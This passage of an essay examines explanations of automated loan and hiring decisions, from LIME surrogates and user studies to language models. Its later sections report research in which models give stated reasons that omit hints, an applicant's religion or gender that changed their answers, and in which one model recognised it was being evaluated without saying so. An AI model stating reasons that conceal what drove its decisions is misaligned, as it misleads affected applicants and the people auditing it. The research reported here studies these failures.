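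The ideal gas law, for instance, assumes that molecules have no effect on one another. This is false, but the law predicts pressure and volume well under known conditions, and a student who learns it understands gases better. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Those assumptions are far from true, but they let the biologists isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

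Fleisher argues that both LIME and such idealisations help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They show that some factors make no real difference by setting them to zero. They also leave out factors that do make a difference, so that people can concentrate on the pattern that interests them. For example, LIME considers only small changes to a person's data, because those are the changes she is most likely to be able to make.

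A refused applicant could easily confuse the last two uses. If LIME gives no weight to her time in the job, the model may not use that feature, or only large changes in it may affect the decision. The second could be true for the applicant whose file says one year instead of twelve. Changing one year to two might make no difference, while the correct figure would have got her the loan. But she would probably take the zero weight to mean that her job record didn't matter, and not check it.

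Physicists who use the ideal gas law know what it leaves out and when it fails, and they can switch to a more exact equation. They also have no stake in what it leaves out. An applicant who is refused a loan often doesn't know that the explanation she received is simplified, and the lender that chose the simplification may benefit if she doesn't object.

Students also take the gas law on trust, but their teacher gains nothing by misleading them, and many scientists have tested the law. People could place similar trust in a surrogate if someone independent checked it against the real model. Without that check, Fleisher's comparison applies better to a lender's own developers than to its customers. Developers can act on even a rough explanation, as when LIME showed that an image classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

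Fleisher concedes that explanation tools often disagree and that successful uses may still be rare, and argues only that surrogates can provide understanding in principle. Fleisher sets a stricter condition for an organisation that tells someone why it refused her. The reasons it gives must be true. If a lender cites her low income, her income must have driven the decision. The letter about renting fails this test even if the surrogate behind it is a good idealisation.

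*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) also allows explanations that are not literally true, provided they are as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations". It compares them to an underground map, which distorts distances but must show the right lines, stations and connections. By this standard, the letter about renting is not an acceptable simplification, because it describes a connection that doesn't exist.

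Disclosing that letter's limits would not fix it. Honest disclosure would mean telling the applicant that the reasons came from a different model, and the applicant would then have no grounds for relying on them.

### Holding machines to human standards

Zerilli defends short explanations by comparing them with the reasons people give for their own decisions. A council that bans tall buildings might say that it wants to protect nearby parks. Nobody demands scans of the councillors' brains, although a brain is at least as hard to read as a neural network. Zerilli argues that if a brief statement of beliefs and aims is enough to judge a human decision, it should normally be enough for a machine that does the same job, and that demanding much more of the machine would be a double standard.

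Zerilli sets two main conditions for an explanation. It must be brief and meaningful, like the reasons people give one another, and it must let someone predict what the system will do much better than by chance. In a simplified example, a parole tool rates prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence ranks above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness, or if they have many past offences. It also counts good behaviour in their favour. Anyone who knew this could predict that the tool would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk. If the tool instead treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, someone who knew that could challenge its legality without knowing its weights.

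Zerilli accepts that some cases require a deeper explanation, such as when a system malfunctions or relies on a link that seems to make no sense. In one well-known case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor told only that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk could not have judged whether to act on the prediction.

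Some existing tools would fail Zerilli's prediction test. In the FinRegLab study, the features LIME named were hardly a better guide to the complex models' refusals than features picked at random, though the better SHAP tools did well.

A surrogate can pass the test and still give false reasons. The one that cited renting nearly always matched the lender's decision. Zerilli treats successful prediction as a way to verify that the stated factors affected the outcome, but home ownership predicted the decisions only because it was correlated with features the lender did use. Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which a model uses age and criminal record but an explanation of it cites race. Zerilli calls the explanation misleading to a degree but still valuable if it predicts the scores, because it picks up a real correlation. It might help a regulator looking for unequal effects, but not a defendant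 who needs to know which entries in his file to check.

The comparison with people also has limits. Zerilli assumes that explanations of these systems raise no problem of bad faith because the systems have no hidden motives, but the lender that chooses the explanation may have some. An applicant can ask a loan officer follow-up questions and notice contradictions, but a letter doesn't give her that chance. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake across thousands of applications. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) cites the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argue that automated systems should be more transparent than people.

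Equal treatment would not excuse false reasons. American lenders must give their real reasons, so a loan officer who writes down a false reason for refusing a loan breaks the same rule as a lender that relies on a surrogate model.

### Justifying the decision instead

Babic and colleagues think that the charge of rationalisation is correct, and that people need a justification more than an explanation. They distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that make an action right. Suppose John gives blood because he wants a free test for an infection he may have. That explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have seen a doctor without putting other patients at risk. Tools such as LIME are meant to give the reasons that produced a decision, and Babic and colleagues think they fail to do so, but a justification only has to give the reasons that make the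 decision right.

They compare this to an appeal in an American court, where the appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what the trial judge was actually thinking. Scientists also don't fully understand how paracetamol works, but people trust it because they trust the institutions that test and approve medicines. Understanding a system doesn't always make it acceptable. If a clear formula for allocating organs lowered a patient's chances because the patient drove a red sports car, people would trust the formula less once they understood it.

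In Babic and colleagues' main example, an algorithm puts a black patient called Tom 57th in a queue of 100 people for a kidney. The first 50 places all go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place. One possible defence is that the places were drawn at random, but they think a lottery would ordinarily be the wrong way to share out scarce organs. They extend the right to a justification to loans and hiring. They would leave the moral reasoning to people. They would expect justifications mainly for sensitive decisions, and in less serious cases a person might have to apply for one.

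Łukasz Górski makes a similar argument about credit scoring in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can formally satisfy the rules while telling the customer nothing she can use. Developers need to know how a model reached its result, but a customer needs the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. A Polish court that consults an expert can't justify its decision just by saying that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a refusal just by citing a credit score.

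Unlike Babic and colleagues, Górski thinks software could help write these justifications. A language model could combine the customer's data with the output of explanation tools, and a layer of fixed rules would help keep it accurate. Górski notes that the results might sound convincing but be wrong, since language models can present false information as fact. If the explanation tool named the wrong feature, the language model could make that wrong reason sound more convincing.

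A justification can still be useful when nobody knows the actual grounds for a decision. A lender can defend its general policy by showing that its model predicts default well, uses only relevant data and doesn't treat groups unfairly. Outsiders can test those claims against the results. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes because the explanations people want are often impossible to extract. But Tom can see only his own place in the queue, so someone with access to the whole list would have to notice the pattern.

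For an individual refusal, the missing grounds are a more serious problem. A lender could refuse someone because of her race and then cite her late payments, which might be a good reason to refuse a loan. Babic and colleagues admit that people can give false justifications, but they reply that a stated reason at least gives others something to examine. They also accept that an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, so even in their own comparison the real motive sometimes matters.

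The comparison with appeals has another weakness. An appeal court normally accepts the facts that the trial court found, after both sides had a chance to dispute them. A refused applicant has had no such chance, and the lender's facts may be wrong. If the lender recorded that she had been in her job for one year when she had been there for twelve, even a persuasive justification for refusing someone with one year would be worthless to her.

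She would be better off with both. If the lender told her that the model had counted her one year in the job against her, and explained why it treats short employment as a risk, she could correct the figure. An applicant whose record was accurate could dispute whether short employment is a fair reason to refuse a loan.

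## What people make of short and full explanations

A refused applicant can challenge a decision only if she notices something wrong with it. A longer explanation gives her more to check but is harder to read. Several experiments have measured how people cope with shorter and fuller explanations. Some put volunteers in the applicant's place, while others asked them to use a model's predictions in a task.

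### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area and distance from the subway. Those who had a model to help them also saw the same predicted prices, whichever version of the model they had. Some had a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, while others had one that used all eight features. Some could see the formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predictions.

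The first experiment divided 1,250 participants about equally among these four groups and a fifth that had no model. After practising on ten apartments, they judged twelve more. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and no formula, although participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

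The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, because it did not account for how odd the combination was. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 people and prices closer to the American average gave the same result. The effect was weaker for a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, where the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the formula's prediction.

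Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and the formula no longer made a difference. In a fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula did worse again, but among those who were warned there was no significant difference.

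People understood the two-feature formula best but were still worse at catching its mistake, which complicates the argument for readable models. The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake, so the results offer little support for any particular limit on length, such as the American rule of thumb of four reasons. But when the researchers looked back at the first two experiments, they found that people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

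The participants were using a model that wasn't judging them. A refused applicant knows her own circumstances and has a reason to look for mistakes. If the explanation included her job record, she would probably notice an error in it more readily than a stranger would notice a spare bathroom.

### What legal experts found missing

*The explanation dialogues* asked lawyers to judge explanations on a customer's behalf. It approached about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The questionnaire asked them to imagine being the in-house legal adviser of a bank whose model, trained on German credit records, had refused a customer.

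All nine participants saw a SHAP chart of the features that mattered most across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table with two counterfactuals, or a pair of rules, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval. They assessed each type of explanation for a customer the model had correctly classified as high risk and for one it had misclassified. Their answers hardly differed between the two customers, so the explanations apparently did little to help them tell a mistaken refusal from a correct one.

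The experts found the general chart the least useful, because it contained nothing about the customer. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help someone contest the decision, but most did not think they were enough to check whether it was lawful and fair. One expert praised them for showing a customer how to improve her creditworthiness but did not see how they would help her assess the risk of discrimination. The experts were evenly divided on the individual SHAP chart. One participant thought it would at least tell customers "where to further inquire". The rules left experts unsure what would happen if other circumstances changed too.

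The experts mainly wanted more detail about the features that had affected this customer, including how much each had counted, rather than a longer list of features. They also wanted plain text alongside the charts to give the reasons for the decision, and some wanted the individual explanation combined with a general account of the model. Two of the six interviewees argued strongly for a justification, much as Babic and colleagues do. One complained that the explanations mostly left out the arguments a customer would want to make.

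Nine experts are too few to represent the profession, and the researchers don't claim they do. The experts were also guessing what an average customer would understand. Many found the explanations hard to follow themselves, which suggests customers would struggle too, but only a test with customers could show this.

### People in the applicant's place

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, tested explanations on 8,860 UK adults. Participants imagined that they were applying for credit and decided whether to accept or challenge five decisions, one approval and four refusals. Three of the refusals were wrong. Participants earned money for correct answers, and each received one of four kinds of explanation at random:

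- **Data overview:** all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but nothing about how the algorithm used them.
- **Feature list:** only the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt.
- **Combined:** the feature list with sources and averages added.
- **Combined with rule:** the same, plus the exact rule that decided the case.

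The table shows the results. Some figures may be a percentage point out because of rounding.

| | Data overview | Feature list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people did** | | | | |
| Judged decisions correctly overall | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too much on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
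| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| **What people understood** | | | | |
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| **What people thought** | | | | |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Nearly all participants caught the data error, a debt collection account that was not in the applicant's true profile. The other two mistakes were in the algorithm. It refused one applicant with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt collection accounts, and another with £280,000 because it did not use income. Participants couldn't look these two mistakes up, so they had to judge whether the decision made sense.

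The last two columns of the table give the clearest evidence about fuller explanations, because those two versions differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding the rule made people less likely to challenge each of the three wrong refusals, by 12 percentage points in the single-feature case. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it and stopped asking whether it was a good rule, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

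Someone who challenged every refusal would have got four of the five decisions right, or 80%. But 94% of the people who saw the data overview accepted the one correct refusal, about the same share as in the other groups, so the overview did not simply make people more suspicious.

None of the four explanations was as short as an American refusal letter. Even the feature list covered every feature the algorithm had considered, including the wrong entry, and participants had the applicant's true profile to compare it with. The experiment didn't test how people fare when a letter leaves out the wrong entry. The algorithm was also a simple decision tree, and a rule for a model with hundreds of features would be much harder to read.

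Participants only had to decide whether to challenge a decision, not gather evidence or persuade a lender, so the results don't measure whether a challenge would succeed. Freiesleben and colleagues note that researchers have studied contesting much less than recourse. An expert acting for the applicant might make better use of the exact rule than members of the public did.

### Preferences and perceived fairness

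Researchers have also asked people which explanations they like. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) analysed answers that 698 American adults gave in 2022. Each participant read one of six scenarios, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan refusal, and ranked six explanations of it. The complete explanation, which described all the causes, did best overall on every measure, including understandability and usefulness. But people who read about the loan refusal liked the complete explanation less than people in the other scenarios did. They preferred a short counterfactual about employment and income, or a short comparison with someone who got the loan.

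About a fifth of participants explained their rankings by referring to particular features. Some liked an explanation because it named something they already believed was important. One wrote that "income matters". These participants preferred explanations that seemed plausible, so they might also have ranked the false letter about renting highly.

Other research also finds that people like counterfactuals after bad news. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports that people generally consider them easier to act on than lists of features, although a counterfactual that doesn't fit a person's needs may be worse than a list. However, counterfactuals scored lower for understanding than explanations based on features in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), where participants decided on loan applications with an AI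 system's help.

Some of the reasons people want an explanation may have little to do with finding mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers each chose between two hiring systems eight times. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered a "meaningful explanation" instead of none. The right to human review of a rejection added 15.6 points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants added 28.5.

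Job seekers did not value explanations more in systems that made more errors, as they should have if they wanted explanations mainly to correct errors. Wang and colleagues found the same for the right to a review and think that applicants may value fair procedures partly for their own sake. The choices offered to job seekers did not describe what the explanation would contain, so we cannot tell from their answers how long people want it to be.

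An explanation can make a decision seem fairer whether or not the decision is fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they received clear, individual reasons for it, whether the decision came from a person or a machine. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports on people who used an unfair model to predict who would pass the bar exam. Those who received all the explanatory material followed the model 82.6% of the time, and the others 69.5%. The share of people who rated the model as fair was highest in the two groups that received the most explanation.

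### A short notice with more on request

To avoid overloading people, a lender could send a short notice and offer the full record to anyone who asks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's formula until the user requests it, but they did not test this. One of the legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* also argued for layered explanations. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes a plain summary that readers can expand to see what influenced the result, but leaves evaluation for later work.

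Some evidence from other settings supports putting the simple account first. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites one in which people benefited from seeing simplified feedback before the details. Another suggests that a general explanation can help people form a more accurate picture of a system before they look at individual cases. These findings don't establish whether a refused applicant would ask for the fuller account or be able to use it.

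In the British experiment, 74% of the people who saw the feature list thought the information was sufficient, compared with 62% of those who saw the data overview, but the feature-list group caught fewer of the algorithm's mistakes. Applicants may likewise be satisfied with a short notice, which is a reason to doubt that many would request the full record. A line saying that the notice is incomplete might prompt them to.

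In the same experiment, people found the wrong entry about equally well with or without the exact decision rule, but those who saw the rule were less likely to question a bad decision. This suggests putting the applicant's data before the rule in that record. The rule could go in a further layer for a lawyer or other expert.

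## Decisions made with a language model and the reasons it states

A language model can write an explanation of any length in plain English, so a lender could use one to give applicants as much detail as they want. Organisations also use these models to screen applications and draft decisions. According to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" rely on AI tools to filter and rank applicants, though not all of those tools are language models. A language model can process the full text of an application, without a fixed list of features or points, and generate reasons along with its answer.

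### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

Suppose a language model reads an applicant's file and answers "refuse", and the lender asks it why. The model generates its reply as it generates any other text, by repeatedly picking a likely next piece. A reply that cites the applicant's late payments fits both the file and the refusal, so the model may well produce it even if late payments had no effect on the decision. LIME at least runs the model it is explaining on altered copies of the applicant's data before it names a feature, whereas the language model states its reason without any such check.

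Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. That reasoning can affect the decision, because the model generates its answer partly from it. But the model can still draw on the whole file, and the person's name or writing style could influence the answer without appearing as a reason.

A stated reason can therefore have the faults of both refusal letters, the incomplete one and the one about renting. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes between the same two faults in language models. Fluent writing makes either fault harder to notice. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent but ungrounded reason for a credit decision is "more persuasive than the correct one".

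### Hints that changed the answer

Researchers have tested models' stated reasoning by adding cues to exam questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an answer favoured by a supposed expert could sway models' answers without being mentioned in their written reasoning (recounted in *Lie to Me*, Young, 2026).

For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

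Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. A hint switched the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

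DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases in this test, almost twice its earlier rate. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the criteria for acknowledgement were broader, and the model itself may have changed. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate to 82.6%. The percentages therefore depend on the test and the classification as well as the model, but every model sometimes left out a hint that had changed its answer.

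A refused applicant would probably see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The models were told only to select an answer, which may explain part of the gap, but a lender that based its letter on the final answer would still leave the hint out.

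### Loans, jobs and university places

Exam hints are artificial, so tests on applications are more relevant here. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. A language model suggested factors that might affect the decisions, such as gender or a formal writing style. Software then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers reported a factor if it changed approval rates by more than chance could explain and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the two versions received different decisions.

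In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version and approved the other. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times and cited religion in neither. It treated the ratio as a decisive problem when it refused the loan, but as outweighed by good credit when it approved it. Across the 2,500 applications, it approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more loans. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed.

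A refusal letter based on that reasoning would cite a real entry in the applicant's file but give no sign that religion had played a part. This would defeat the anti-discrimination purpose of American credit notices.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found that five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, usually without citing gender. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. These effects are small, so most refused applicants would have been refused either way. The software may also have changed more than the intended factor in some applications, although the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed factors after a quality check.

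Some evidence also supports stated reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five models predict how another model would answer a slightly different case, such as a similar patient of a different age. Explanations from the model that made the decision eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors across the 18 models tested. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

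Those explanations would partly pass Zerilli's prediction test. But 5–15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. Good predictions can also rest on false reasons, as with the surrogate that cited renting.

### What tracing the computation has achieved

Since stated reasons can be wrong, a regulator might want an account of the language model's computation. Publishing the model's weights would not provide one, because the weights do not correspond to features such as income. Researchers have partly succeeded in tracing what happens inside such models.

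Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a "replacement model" with 30 million components, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these components affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they went back to the original model and replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, it answered "Sacramento".

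The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model is also a kind of surrogate, so they treat its results as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model. A lender would face a harder task, because an application is much longer than a question about Dallas and may contain many facts that matter in combination.

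In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' internal mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proven difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses tools for this in monitoring, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Lewis Smith and co-authors in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

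Lindsey also worries that written reasoning will become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More capable models may therefore not give more faithful reasons.

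One way to translate a language model's internal activity into text is to train two models together, one to describe the activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model had recognised that it was being evaluated but had not said so.

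The method can also reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender. That could alert a hiring system's auditor, but it wouldn't show that gender had changed a decision. The descriptions are generated text too, and the training does not directly reward faithfulness. Auditors need to confirm them in other ways, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, someone would still have to work out how those neurons together led to a particular refusal.

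For now, nobody can give a refused loan applicant a complete description of how a large language model reached its decision. An expert could still rerun the decision if the lender had kept the exact version of the model, its instructions, its settings and all the input it was given for that decision. The Houston teachers wanted to do the same with their scores.

### Leaving the decision to a person or a readable rule

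A regulator could ban language models from deciding cases where the law requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". The ban would be easy to write but hard to enforce when an official signs a draft that a model wrote. If the draft influenced her, the reasons it states might not be the ones that led either her or the model to the decision.

A less restrictive approach, similar to Leonelli's proposal, would use the model only to extract facts from documents and leave the decision to a readable rule, such as a points table. The lender could take the reasons for a refusal from the table, but the applicant would need to see the extracted facts in case the model had misread a document.

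The lender might still use a language model to write the letter, which can cause a different problem if the model leaves out a reason for the refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for American public housing. Its assets are above the $100,000 limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, correctly explained that the assets were too high but left out the home. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

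Arunkumar V tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including rules for food assistance and student aid. An explanation passed if changing some or all of the facts it cited could reverse the decision. When several reasons applied, the strongest commercial models' explanations passed 92–99% of the time, compared with 23–70% for the smallest models. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

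Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal this problem, because an explanation can give only true reasons and still give too few. Three small models did best when the prompt included every reason calculated from the rules, and 95% of their explanations then passed. A larger model's pass rate fell from 97% to 58% when it had to explain decisions without seeing the rules.

A language model is therefore best used here to put into words the reasons that other software has worked out. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) similarly recommends that lenders use language models to describe auditable rankings of features, but not to replace the methods that produce them. Someone still has to check that the letter explaining the decision matches the ranking.

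### Testing the reasons by changing the file

If language models make decisions, a regulator could require organisations to test the reasons the models state. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes changing one thing in the input, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions what was changed in the input. If the explanation is faithful, either both happen or neither does.

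Suppose a lender's language model refuses an applicant and cites her card use and late payments. Her file lists one year in her job when the truth is twelve. The model's answers vary from run to run, so a tester runs each version of the file 100 times and gets these invented results:

| Version of the file | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 8 |
| Same facts in different words | 10 |
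| Card use improved to the lender's benchmark | 11 |
| Late payments improved to the benchmark | 9 |
| Both improved to the benchmark | 13 |
| Twelve years in the job instead of one | 71 |

The reworded file shows how much a change that shouldn't matter can affect the result. Improving either stated factor alone has about the same effect, and with 100 runs, differences this small could easily be chance. The tester also has to improve both together, because each might be enough for a refusal on its own, like the family's assets and home. If the model had approved that version in 80 runs, the stated reasons would have been important even though neither made a difference alone. It approved that version in only 13, so the stated reasons had little effect on this refusal. Correcting the job record, which the model did not cite, made approval likely.

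The tester should also read the explanations for the 71 approvals. If they attribute the approvals to the applicant's good credit history and never mention her twelve years in the job, they have the same fault as the explanation for the original refusal.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows why such tests need controls. Small models answered quiz questions by choosing among candidates such as films, then named a fact missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not hold up with three other models or with more candidates. In the test with more candidates, even an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile the model had criticised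 than when added to one it hadn't mentioned. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was already in the profile, an error that anyone with the file could find without a test.

The tester also needs access to everything the model reads, which may include more than the applicant's file. Some systems show the model earlier cases as a guide. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), changing the recorded outcomes of three such cases from refusal to approval raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect to about 22 points. A test that changed only the applicant's data would miss this influence.

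The test in the table takes 600 runs, far more than the 50 queries Stewart would allow each person. If the lender removed the randomness from the model's answers, one run of each version might be enough. Rastogi did this, and the models made the same choice all 1,264 times they were asked an unchanged question again. But a single run doesn't show how close the decision was, and the lender would have to remove the randomness from its real decisions too.

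It would make more sense for the lender to run the tests before sending the letter, and to name only factors that had changed the result. An auditor could then use a method like that of Arcuschin and colleagues to look for patterns across many applicants. Their method found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences they had planted in a model's instructions. It can only find influences that a person or program has selected for testing, so the applicant should be able to ask for tests too.
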